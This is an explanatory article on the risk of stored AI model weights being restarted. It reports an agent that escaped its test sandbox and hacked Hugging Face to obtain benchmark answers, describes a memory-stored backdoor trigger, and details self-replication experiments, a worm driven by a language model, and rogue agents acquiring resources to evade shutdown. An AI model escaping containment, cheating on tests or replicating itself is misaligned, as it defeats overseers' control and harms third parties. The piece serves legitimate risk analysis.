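# Dormant copies of AI models and the risk of their reactivation

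## Stored weights, running models and what dormancy means

A dormant copy of an AI model is a stored set of files that is not running but could be started. After a company withdraws a model or a government orders its servers switched off, the model's files may remain on a backup drive, in a research archive or on the computers of people who downloaded them. Reactivation means starting such a copy again, whether a person, a program or another AI system does it. Most reactivation is harmless, as when researchers rerun old models to check earlier results or companies bring back a previous version because a new one disappoints. It becomes a safety problem when the model is dangerous, for instance because it can break into computer networks, can help people make weapons or tends to act against the wishes of those responsible for it.

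### What a model consists of

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. In a language model, ordinary software uses the weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next fragment, picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights normally stay fixed during this process, so a copy saved today and loaded in ten years would behave much as it does now. It would have no record of what other copies had done in the meantime unless somebody had saved one.

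Stored weights do nothing until someone turns them into a running copy by loading them onto suitable hardware, usually graphics processors (GPUs), along with software that carries out the calculation. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which converts text into numbers and back), a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Anyone may download and keep such a model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and outsiders send in requests and receive answers.

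A bare model only produces output. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and the ability to work through many steps. The model and harness together make an agent. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer, the harness executes the request and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. The harness also holds passwords and determines which actions need a person's approval. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) argues that the harness largely determines how much damage a bad model does. A fairly ordinary model can do substantial harm in a harness with too many privileges, while one with malicious tendencies may do nothing if it has no authority to act. The danger of restarting stored weights therefore depends on the harness as well as the weights.

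The size of a weights file in bytes is the number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers often train with 16 bits per parameter and later round the weights to eight or four bits, which shrinks the file but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size | Time to send at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
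| 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | 53 minutes |
| 27 billion | 16 | 54 GB | 12 hours |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1 TB | 9 days |

These figures are calculated, and real files run slightly larger because compressed formats also store scaling factors. The connection speed is that of a slow home line. At 10 gigabits per second, which a data centre can reach, the largest file would take about 13 minutes to transfer. The smallest fits on a cheap memory stick and the largest on a portable drive. The largest size is realistic for current models, since *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the leading open models at around 1 TB.

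Training an AI model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training and then run on a cluster of only a few. Anyone who has the stored weights can skip training and needs only enough hardware to run the model.

### Rogue AI and rogue deployments

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it. Newspapers have used the phrase for quite different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody's system, and breaking out means leaving the environment where the AI's developers had confined it. Both had happened by the time the essay appeared in October 2026. The other two types, full escape and infiltration by an insider, had not.

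Sourbut's main example is an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how the company announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure, and how OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether models can exploit known software flaws. According to Scientific American, OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to see the models' full abilities. The agent found a way out of its supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's hidden answers.

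The definition above depends on control rather than motive. The incident meets it because OpenAI had no right to direct an attack on another company's servers and had not meant to launch one. One commentator quoted by Scientific American objected that the agent had "not gone rogue", because it had a task and cheated to complete it, which is a fair account of its motive.

Many people who hear the word "escape" picture an AI that copies itself onto other servers and runs there, independently of the organisation that built it. *AI escaped its sandbox what does that actually mean*, which explains the same incident to readers who do not write code, calls this autonomous exfiltration and distinguishes it from what happened at Hugging Face. When an agent breaks out of a test environment and its weights stay where they were, the operator can still stop the computation at its source, but an AI that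 has moved its weights elsewhere may leave files behind after every running copy has stopped.

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines a rogue deployment as any deployment of a model in which the developer's safety measures are absent. The AI itself can start one by hacking its data centre and running there unseen, or by copying itself to unmonitored servers. So can people who steal the weights or run them inside the company without permission. The term is wider than "rogue AI" because it also covers a stolen model that does exactly what the thief asks. Redwood Research expects rogue deployments inside a company to be harder to prevent than theft of the weights, since the weights are a very large file that upload limits could catch. But they would be easier to end, because the company knows where the data centre is and can shut it down.

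Any catastrophe of this kind has two stages, the launch of the unprotected deployment and then the harm it does. Redwood Research argues that the first is easy and the second hard. An AI or a person with access to the weights might need only twenty lines of simple code to start an unmonitored copy, but amassing dangerous amounts of power takes a lot of work, and under supervision any step could be detected. A dormant copy has not yet been launched, and restarting it outside its safeguards would create a rogue deployment. A developer could also reactivate an old model behind its current monitoring, which would not be a rogue deployment.

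The definition fits closed models best, because developers do not monitor open-weight models that people download and run on their own computers, and for most of these models nobody expected that monitoring.

### Who holds a dormant copy

Dormant copies differ most in who holds them, because the holder decides who can restart them and whether anybody else knows that they exist.

The most orderly case is a developer's archive, where the developer is the custodian, the organisation that holds the copy and controls access to it. Even an archive seldom holds just one file. Barnett describes how frontier developers train a model as many instances of its weights on different hardware and save numerous checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at successive points in training. Deleting only the final version leaves the earlier checkpoints in place. Developers usually wait until late in training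 to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so an early checkpoint may have much of the finished model's knowledge but refuse few such requests.

A publicly released model has no custodian. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that a developer cannot recall weights once it has released them. Anyone who downloaded the model can restart it at any time without asking permission or telling anyone. When a release goes only to a limited group, Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that no member of the group has made another copy.

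A thief or a rogue system may also leave a hidden copy, possibly without the developer or any authority knowing. Surveillance that begins after a theft starts too late to reveal the copy. Gruetzemacher (2026) mentions in passing in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI under containment might leave dormant clones on distributed devices. This is a conjecture about future systems and is not based on any recorded case.

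One model can exist in all of these forms at once, and a copy changes category when someone new obtains it. If a thief copies a file from an archive, the archive copy remains and the thief has a hidden one. If the thief then posts the file online, the hidden copy becomes public. The developer has no comparable way to reverse these changes, because even after recovering a stolen drive, it cannot tell whether the thief duplicated it first.

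### Agents stored as text

Some agents can be copied without copying any weights. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in early 2026, defines each agent by a few text files that set out its name, character and standing instructions. These files total about 50 KB, and anyone can download the rest of the framework for free. A separate language model does the reasoning, and the framework usually contacts it over the internet.

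Copying such an agent takes little skill. If it has its owner's login details for a cloud service, it can rent a virtual server, install the framework, transfer its own text files and start the new instance. Sending 50 KB takes less than a tenth of a second at the slow home speed in the table above, while a 1 TB set of weights is 20 million times larger. Writers on AI safety use the name "personality self-replicators" for agents that spread by copying their personality in this way without human help. Self-replication in the stricter sense means that an AI system sets up a working copy of a model on another machine. This is harder, and researchers have tested it in experiments.

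The weak point of these agents is that they rely on someone else's model. The company that provides the model can refuse their requests if it recognises them, the hosting company can close the server, and an agent that runs out of money loses access to both the model and the server. But the text files are not tied to any one provider, so an agent refused by one company can keep running by switching to another provider or to an open-weight model on rented hardware.

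Text agents would probably cause the same kinds of harm as computer viruses: scams, phishing, spam and the use of computing power that other people pay for. A dangerous model spreading with its own weights would be more serious. Text agents change more easily than viruses or models, since anyone, including the agent, can edit their files, and the versions that happen to spread best become the most common.

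Such files count as dormant copies when no instance is running. They are easy to overlook among millions of other small documents, and the agent's abilities are not fixed when the files are stored. An agent that performed poorly in 2026 because its model was weak would perform better if someone restarted it from the same 50 KB with a better model.

### Dormant instructions in a running system

In AI security, "dormant" can also describe an instruction hidden in a system that is already running. Matsuoka, of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, analyses this danger under the name "Order 66", after a fictional command that turns a trusted army against those it had protected. In the example, many copies of one agent work in an office and share a memory record that contains a concealed rule. They work normally for months, until an ordinary-looking email arrives with the combination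 of topics that triggers the rule. The agents with enough privileges then delete files and backups.

Matsuoka models such a backdoor as a policy with two branches. Let x be the current input, e the surroundings (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), m the stored memory and h the state of the harness. A trigger function T(x, e, m, h) equals 0 in ordinary use, and the system acts as a normal agent would. When T equals 1, the system chooses its actions from a malicious distribution instead. The trigger rule can be stored in the weights, the memory or a plugin attached to the harness, so replacing the model does not always remove it. Experiments have shown that the parts of this attack work separately, but Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of a real case that went through the whole sequence.

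Before a dormant copy of a model can do anything outside its own machine, someone has to find hardware for it, load it, and give it tools and passwords. A dormant instruction is already in a running system, so it needs only a trigger, which can be a sentence in an email, and it acts with whatever access that system has. Defenders look for dormant instructions in the behaviour and memory of working agents, and for dormant copies by checking disks, downloads and unexplained computation. The two can also occur together. A stored model may have a backdoor in its weights, and an organisation that restores an agent from backup after an attack may restore the hidden instruction with it.

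### Threat models built around running systems

Most published threat models concern AI that is running. Gruetzemacher adopts the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers systems that "operate outside of anyone's control", and a model stored on a disk is not operating. Redwood Research's examples of rogue deployment all involve models in use, and Sourbut classifies activities. This emphasis is reasonable because a stored model can't break into other systems unless someone runs it.

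Barnett comes closest to treating storage itself as a problem, arguing that a catastrophically dangerous model remains a problem after its developer claims to have deleted it, because nobody can yet prove to other states that every copy is gone. But Barnett's proposed remedy is to monitor the hardware that models run on, which would detect a stored copy only when someone tried to run it.

Few authors have asked whether a stored copy of a dangerous model poses a different risk from a running one. The answer depends on how likely someone or something is to restart the copy and how much harm would follow. The closest evidence on both points comes from outside AI, from viruses kept in laboratory freezers and malware that returned after the police had shut it down.

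## Comparing the risk of a stored copy with that of a running one

Risk analysts usually combine the probability of an event with the harm it would do. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI risk over time, follows this convention and defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour. On this definition, a model's risk changes with the available computing power and the conditions of use. Two copies of a model with identical weights can therefore carry very different risks if one is running on a server and the other is stored offline.

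A simple mathematical model makes the comparison concrete. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured how often people restart dangerous AI models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly uses illustrative values to translate companies' safety thresholds for cyber risk into expected annual harm under different release conditions.

### A running copy

Suppose that a running copy does harm at a constant rate h, and that defenders find and stop running copies at a constant rate d, so the chance of stopping a copy tomorrow does not depend on how long it has already run. The chance that it is still running after time t is e^(−dt), where e is about 2.718. Engineers use the same formula for the lifetimes of components, and *Exponential*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives the average lifetime as one divided by the rate.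 The copy therefore runs for 1/d on average and does an expected harm of h/d.

If a running copy does $1 million of harm a year and defenders take three months on average to stop it, the expected harm is $250,000. If the chance of stopping it is the same each day, there is a 2% chance that it is still running after a year. Halving the average time to stop it halves the expected harm.

The expected harm is higher if running copies can start other running copies. If each does so at a rate g that is lower than d, the expected harm from a copy and all its descendants is h/(d − g). In the example, if each copy starts three others a year, the expected harm rises from $250,000 to $1 million. If g is higher than d, the copies multiply faster than defenders remove them, and the harm keeps growing until something else limits it, such as a shortage of hardware.

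### Many stored copies

A stored copy does no harm until someone or something restarts it. The reactivation rate, λ, is the expected number of harmful restarts per stored copy per year. If λ = 0.001, the average time before a harmful restart of a single copy would be a thousand years.

The chance that one copy stays dormant for T years is exp(−λT). If the restarts of N copies are independent, these chances multiply, so the chance that all of them stay dormant is exp(−NλT) and the chance of at least one restart is 1 − exp(−NλT).

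The expected number of restarts is NλT. This can include several restarts of the same copy, since restarting a copy does not use up its file. If a restarted copy does as much harm as any other running copy and defenders find it equally fast, the expected harm is NλT × h/d.

Over five years, the expected harm from one stored copy is 0.005 times that from one running copy, or $1,250 in the example. Two hundred stored copies pose as much expected harm as one running copy, and a thousand pose five times as much.

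| Stored copies | Expected restarts in five years | Chance of at least one | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 100 years |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39.3% | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 500 | almost 100% | 4 days |

### When deletion pays

Suppose a thousand copies exist and a government persuades the holders of 990 to delete them. The chance of a harmful restart within five years falls from 99.3% to 4.9%. If 100,000 copies exist, deleting the same share, 99%, leaves a thousand, and the chance is 99.3%. Lowering the chance to 4.9% would require deleting 99.99% of the copies.

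Each deletion reduces the risk more as the number of copies falls. Removing one copy out of a thousand lowers the five-year chance of reactivation by about 0.003 percentage points, while removing one out of ten lowers it by about 0.5 points. By this measure, deletion is worthwhile only if the number of copies left is well below 1/(λT), which is 200 in the example.

If each restart causes separate harm, such as a new batch of fraud, the expected harm is proportional to the number of copies. Deleting 99% of 100,000 copies is then a large gain, because it cuts the expected number of restarts from 500 to 5. But if the first restart does most of the damage, for instance because the model then spreads faster than defenders can stop it, the chance of at least one restart is the better measure, and deletion barely lowers that chance until few copies remain.

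Averages also hide differences in severity. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 restarts do $10,000 of harm each and the other does $240 million. The average is still about $250,000, but the rare disaster accounts for 96% of it. With 100,000 copies, the chance of at least one disaster in five years is 39%, and deleting 99% of the copies cuts it to 0.5%. So deletion can be worthwhile even when some restart is nearly certain, if the worst outcome is rare enough.

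All of this assumes that deletion removes copies at random, but the people who comply with a deletion request are probably the least likely to misuse the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that taking a model down from a platform is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but that motivated ones can find the model rehosted elsewhere or use a copy they have stored.

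Deleting most copies may reduce the risk only slightly if the holders most likely to reactivate the model keep theirs. Suppose ten of the thousand holders each have a reactivation rate of 0.05 a year and the other 990 each have a rate of 0.0005. The average is close to 0.001, and the chance of a restart in five years is again 99.3%. If the 990 low-risk holders delete their copies, the chance falls only to 92%, compared with 4.9% if 990 holders chosen at random delete theirs. Any of the ten remaining holders could also put the file back online, and the number of copies would then rise again.

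### Time without a warning

When there are few copies, storage gives defenders time to fix vulnerable software and prepare a response. At the assumed rate, ten copies would produce a harmful restart once a century on average. With 100,000 copies, the average wait is about four days, so the delay helps very little.

Defenders get no signal from a dormant copy, whereas a running copy uses computing power, sends network traffic and harms people who may report it. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a short online essay, argues that an AI that has escaped its owners faces a conflict between hiding and growing, since large training runs would make it easier to observe, but without improving itself it would gain no advantage over other AIs. A dormant copy is the extreme case, because it is as well hidden as any other file but gains nothing while it is stored.

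In the model, the detection rate d applies only to running copies. Better monitoring of networks and data centres reduces the harm after a restart, but it does not reduce the number of stored copies. It affects λ only if it discourages people from trying to restart them.

The reactivation rate may also depend on what defenders do. Gruetzemacher accepts that an AI may survive, contained, while emergency measures last, but warns that it could start up again once authorities relax them. If that happened, λ would be near zero during the emergency and then jump just as defenders became less vigilant.

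### When anyone can restart the model

For a model that anyone can download, NλT may be so large that a harmful restart is practically certain. It is then more useful to ask how much harm each restart does. Defenders can still reduce that harm by protecting likely targets, which lowers h, or by finding rogue copies sooner, which raises d.

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, reaches much the same conclusion without the mathematics. Capable open-weight models are already widespread, so restricting their availability would not stop illicit users from getting them. Rescorla therefore wants governments to concentrate on the consequences of misuse. They would defend against attacks on computer systems by first securing critical services such as hospitals and power, along with widely used open-source software, and against chemical and biological weapons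 by restricting precursor materials and detecting attempts to buy them.

The number of copies is easiest to control before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer cannot restrict access after release. The framework also makes the threshold depend on how much harm society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in one period and unacceptable in another. Its example of caution is GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

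### Linked copies and an unknown rate

The formula for N copies assumes that each restarts independently of the others, which is seldom true of real copies. Archivists face the same problem with the opposite goal, since they want at least one copy of a document to survive. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues explain that copies often fail together because they share a power supply, an administrator or a piece of software. In a set of 368 disk drives at Berkeley, a single power outage caused 22% of all machine restarts over six months. They conclude that adding copies helps little unless the copies are independent.

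The same reasoning applies to stored models. A thousand backups protected by one company's password behave more like one copy than a thousand, since the same decision or break-in would expose them all. If they were perfectly linked and the group had a reactivation rate of 0.001, the five-year chance of a restart would be 0.5%, compared with 99.3% if each copy had that rate independently. But an intruder who caused that restart would have the whole archive.

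Links between public copies can also produce clusters of restarts. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which people with no special skill can then download and run. One such release could raise the reactivation rate of thousands of copies at once.

Some harmful restarts would come from people with good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is best for the group. If 100 careful researchers each hold a copy of a dangerous model, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to run, there is a 63% chance that at least one will make that mistake.

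The reactivation rate is the least well-supported number in the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the parameters of its scenarios from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, but there is no comparable record of harmful restarts of stored models. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

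A best guess for λ can mislead even if it is right on average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true rate is 0.0001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.0091. The mean is still 0.001, and a thousand copies still produce five expected restarts in five years. But the chance of at least one restart falls from 99.3% to 45%, because most of the expected restarts come from the unlikely case in which there are about 45 of them. An analyst who used only the mean rate would overstate the chance of at least one restart and miss the 10% chance of about 45.

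A changing rate is easier to handle. NIST notes that engineers can approximate it with a series of short periods in which the rate is constant. For a stored model, one adds up the yearly rates and uses the total in place of λT. This method does not explain why the rate rises or falls as a model ages.

### What a copy adds to existing risk

A person who cannot restart one model may use another instead. The debate over open-weight models accounts for this with the idea of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the additional risk that society faces because of open models, relative to a baseline such as closed models or older technology. To assess it, an analyst identifies the threat, works out the risk and the defences that would exist without open models, looks for evidence of the risk they add, asks how easily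 defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties. Six of the seven earlier studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined did not complete these steps.

For stored copies, let H be the harm from a restart and H₀ the harm the person restarting the copy would have done without it. The marginal expected harm is NλT × (H − H₀). If a restart does $250,000 of harm but the person could have done $240,000 with another model, a thousand stored copies add $50,000 of expected harm over five years instead of $1.25 million. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal when a model only repeats abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. OpenAI used this kind of comparison before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave more weight than before to the difference from existing models, because it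 could do little once the models were released.

Marginal risk varies with the type of harm. Kapoor and colleagues found it low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, since users could adapt open image models to a particular victim and run them on a phone or laptop. The cybersecurity finding is now out of date. In 2024 they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models this way, but by July 2026 Rescorla considered AI models very effective at finding and exploiting flaws, and thought the situation favoured attackers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats the overall risk that open models add compared with closed ones as unclear.

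The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose ten organisations each store an equally dangerous model that is equally easy to steal. Each can truthfully say that deleting its copy would change little, because nine others would remain. If all ten reason this way, none will delete its copy, even though deleting all ten would remove the danger.

Developers face the same problem when they compare a new model with those already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model can look safe in this comparison while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It also finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the last one. A baseline without modern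 AI avoids the problem, but it ignores that an equivalent model is already available. The baseline with existing models suits a custodian deciding about one file, but a government deciding about all ten needs to know the total risk.

Restarting a model can add some kinds of harm even when a similar model is already running elsewhere. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that accidents, such as harmful medical advice, probably increase with the number of users. A restarted model that brings in new users would therefore add such accidents.

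Subtracting the baseline harm, H₀, is hardest to justify for a model that acts against its operators' wishes. A criminal who loses access to one model can use another, but a model that pursues its own goals after a restart is itself the source of the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, and treats rogue AI as a new risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense. For a stored model of this kind, H₀ is close to zero unless similar rogue systems are already at large, so nearly all the harm from a restart counts as marginal.

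The main frameworks for open models are of little use to a custodian deciding whether to keep a model that had resisted control. Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover as speculative, and Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Their finding that an easily replaced model poses minimal marginal risk therefore applies only to misuse by people.

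## What it takes to start a stored model again

Restarting a stored model requires an intact file, hardware that can hold it, inference software (the program that does the model's calculations), and money or access to keep everything running. It also requires a harness if the model will do more than answer questions. The reactivation rate λ depends on how many people, programs and AI systems can supply what is needed, and how many of them have a reason to.

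Nobody seems to have published an experiment specifically on restarting models from storage. The closest evidence comes from tests of self-replication, which end with a restart on another machine. The earlier steps, breaking into that machine and moving the file, are unnecessary when the copy is already on a computer its holder controls. The success rates for separate steps are therefore more useful here than the overall rates.

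### An intact file

Starting a stored model again requires complete, readable copies of its weights, tokenizer and architecture description. Developers usually split a large model into many files, and one missing file can stop the model from loading. An encrypted file is useless without its key. Neither a person nor an AI can work out missing weights from the rest without retraining the model.

Destroying one stored copy of a public model does little to prevent its reactivation, because another can be downloaded. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, in which agents had to install a model on a second machine. In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights from the first machine. In some, it worked out that the model was public and downloaded it from Hugging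 Face instead, though nobody had suggested this.

A closed model has no public copy, so only the few people and systems with access to the developer's files, or to a stolen copy, can restart it.

### Hardware that can hold the model

A model's weights generally have to fit in the memory of the processors that run them, with some room left for working data. The largest model in Palisade's experiments has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 GB, so it ran on two 80 GB GPUs. Renting the pair costs $5 to $8 an hour. A model with 27 billion parameters ran on a single GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and Air and colleagues think models of that size can run on consumer graphics cards.

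Frontier models need far more hardware than small ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At eight bits per parameter, the weights alone would take up 5 TB and fill 63 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, though newer chips would reduce that number. Renting 63 GPUs for a year at $1 to $2 an hour each would cost between $550,000 and $1.1 million. A company or a well-funded criminal group could afford that, but someone who only has the files on a few portable drives could not run the model at home.

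People can also run a model on poor hardware if they are willing to wait. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports tests that the two carried out at Anthropic. In one test, as Nolan describes, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, each of which had 4 GB of memory and cost about $55. No single box could hold the model, but together they ran it. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) puts the speed at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second.

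At that speed, $825 worth of equipment produces about 34,000 tokens a day. A 500-token answer takes 21 minutes, and a job that requires an agent to write 100,000 tokens takes three days. That is too slow for a chatbot but may be fast enough for a program that nobody is waiting for.

Saxton tried the opposite compromise and put a model with 1 billion parameters on a small home-automation computer with 4 GB of memory. The file was 768 MB, and the model wrote about 13 tokens a second, faster than its owner could read. It passed six of eight simple checks. One failure was an instruction to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices. Models that run on very cheap hardware are therefore currently either slow or unreliable.

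### Inference software

A person with some technical experience can install the inference software for a popular open model by following published instructions. Problems arise when versions do not match, the processor is unusual or memory runs out. Somebody then has to read the error message and try something else, which AI agents used to do badly.

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, was an early report of AI systems replicating without human help. The task was fairly easy because the agent already had access to the machine and mostly needed ordinary command-line work to start a second copy of itself. In later work by the same group, which Air and colleagues cite, a 32-billion-parameter model with direct access to its target succeeded 70% of the time.

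RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the British government's AI Security Institute, splits replication into separate tasks. The best models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating cloud providers' websites, but struggled to install copies on the machines and to keep their access to those machines. The Institute warned that even a model that passed every task might not manage the whole sequence.

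Palisade tested the whole sequence in 2026. The researchers put an agent on one machine and told it to break into a second and install a working model and a harness there. They had planted one easily exploited flaw in a web application running on the second machine. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they instead installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose files were stored on the first machine. This is close to one AI system reactivating a dormant copy of another.

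| Model doing the work | Runs it did not refuse | Weights reached the second machine | Installed model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 16 |

The widely reported figures, 81% for Opus 4.6 and 33% for Qwen3.6-27B, divide the last column by the first. For a restart, the last two columns matter more, because they show how often an agent that had the weights in place then got the model working. Opus 4.5 did so in 19% of those cases and Opus 4.6, released three months later, in 83%. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one GPU, did so in 59%, although with only 27 cases the true rate could be from about 40% to 75%. Air and colleagues attribute most failures at this stage to transfers that timed out and agents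 that ran out of room in their working memory. A better harness might fix both problems.

Anthropic's tests moved from data-centre machines to unfamiliar consumer devices. A model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) identifies the model as Qwen3.5-9B and adds that it was installing a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so it too was starting another model's weights. Nolan reports that success at this setup task rose from 45% to as much as 84% when earlier copies of a small model left notes for later ones.

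Red Code gives Anthropic's estimate of the time needed to prepare a device as 28 to 51 hours with the 9-billion-parameter model in charge, and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter one. This slowness is a serious handicap for a virus-like program that has to spread faster than defenders can respond, but it matters less for a stored copy that has already been idle for a year.

Closed models raise a problem that none of these tests covered. Their developers have not published the software that runs them, so a thief who took only the weights would also have to steal that software or write a replacement. A developer can restart an old model from its own archive more easily, provided it kept the matching software.

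### A harness

A harness costs nothing. Palisade ran the Qwen models in two open-source ones, Codex CLI and Qwen Code CLI, without tuning either harness for the task. For Claude and GPT, it wrote a simple harness with a single tool, which let the model run commands on the computer.

Good harnesses can also make up for weak models. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that models small enough to run on one GPU did badly in earlier hacking tests mainly because they lacked specialised knowledge and lost track of what they had found. The researchers' harness supplied the missing information and recorded what the model found, and a small model then did much better. So a tester who restarts an old model in a bare chat window may underestimate what someone else could do with the same file and a good harness.

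Permissions are harder to get than code. Saxton considers computing power "no longer the hard part" and worries more about what the model is allowed to control and whether anything outside the model checks its commands.

### Money or stolen computers

A running model needs electricity and continued access to a computer. The person who restarts it usually pays for both. To keep a copy running without a human sponsor, an AI has to earn the money, steal it or take over somebody else's computer.

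In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described this danger as the rogue replication threat model, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues credit METR with defining such agents as a distinct class of threat. At the rental prices above, the 27-billion-parameter model costs $24 to $48 a day to run, so one successful online fraud could pay for weeks of operation. The 5-trillion-parameter model would cost $1,500 to $3,000 a day and would need a steady criminal income or the use of a poorly monitored data centre.

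Running a model on stolen computing power costs nothing. Guan and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto, built an experimental computer worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself) that used an open-weight language model to plan its attacks. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 computers and other devices, all with common security weaknesses. After seven days, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network, and the longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

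Only machines with a GPU ran the language model. When the worm took over a weaker device, such as a household gadget, the copy there sent its prompts to a machine with a GPU. The network therefore needed suitable GPUs on only some of its machines, and a single one could serve many devices that could not run the model.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that the worm's 88% success rate at the copying step depended on helper tools that the researchers had written in advance. However, the researchers chose not to improve its ability to hide.

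### A person, a program or another AI

| Requirement | Person | Pre-set program | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact file | Finds it or downloads another | Looks only where its author told it to | Finds it or downloads another, if public |
| Hardware | Buys, rents or borrows it | Uses the machine it is on | Rents it or, in tests, breaks into it |
| Inference software | Installs and repairs it | Works only if already installed | Installs and repairs it, with mixed success |
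| Harness | Downloads or writes one | Works only if already installed | Downloads or writes one |
| Money or access | Has an account or a budget | Works until an account or password lapses | Needs somebody's account, or steals |

People are still the most likely to restart a stored model, because they can supply everything a restart requires and routinely do so for legitimate reasons. Some run downloaded models on their home computers as a hobby. Human restarts are also hard to prevent by leaving out a component, because a person can move the file from an old setup to a new one.

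A pre-set program is simpler than either alternative and needs no intelligence or motive. It could be a scheduled task that launches a model every Monday or a script that restores a server from backup after a crash. Palisade's experiments relied on such a program. After a successful run, the researchers saved a snapshot of the second machine as the agent had left it. In most later runs, their software restored the snapshot and started the agent again, which it did hundreds of times.

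The snapshot worked because it contained the weights, the inference software and the harness, already configured for the machine. A script that has only the weights, or that finds a different graphics card, will normally stop with an error. An AI trying to start the model is potentially more serious because it could work around these problems. Zhou and Freeman similarly argue that malware using an AI could work out how to use a device that its author had never seen.

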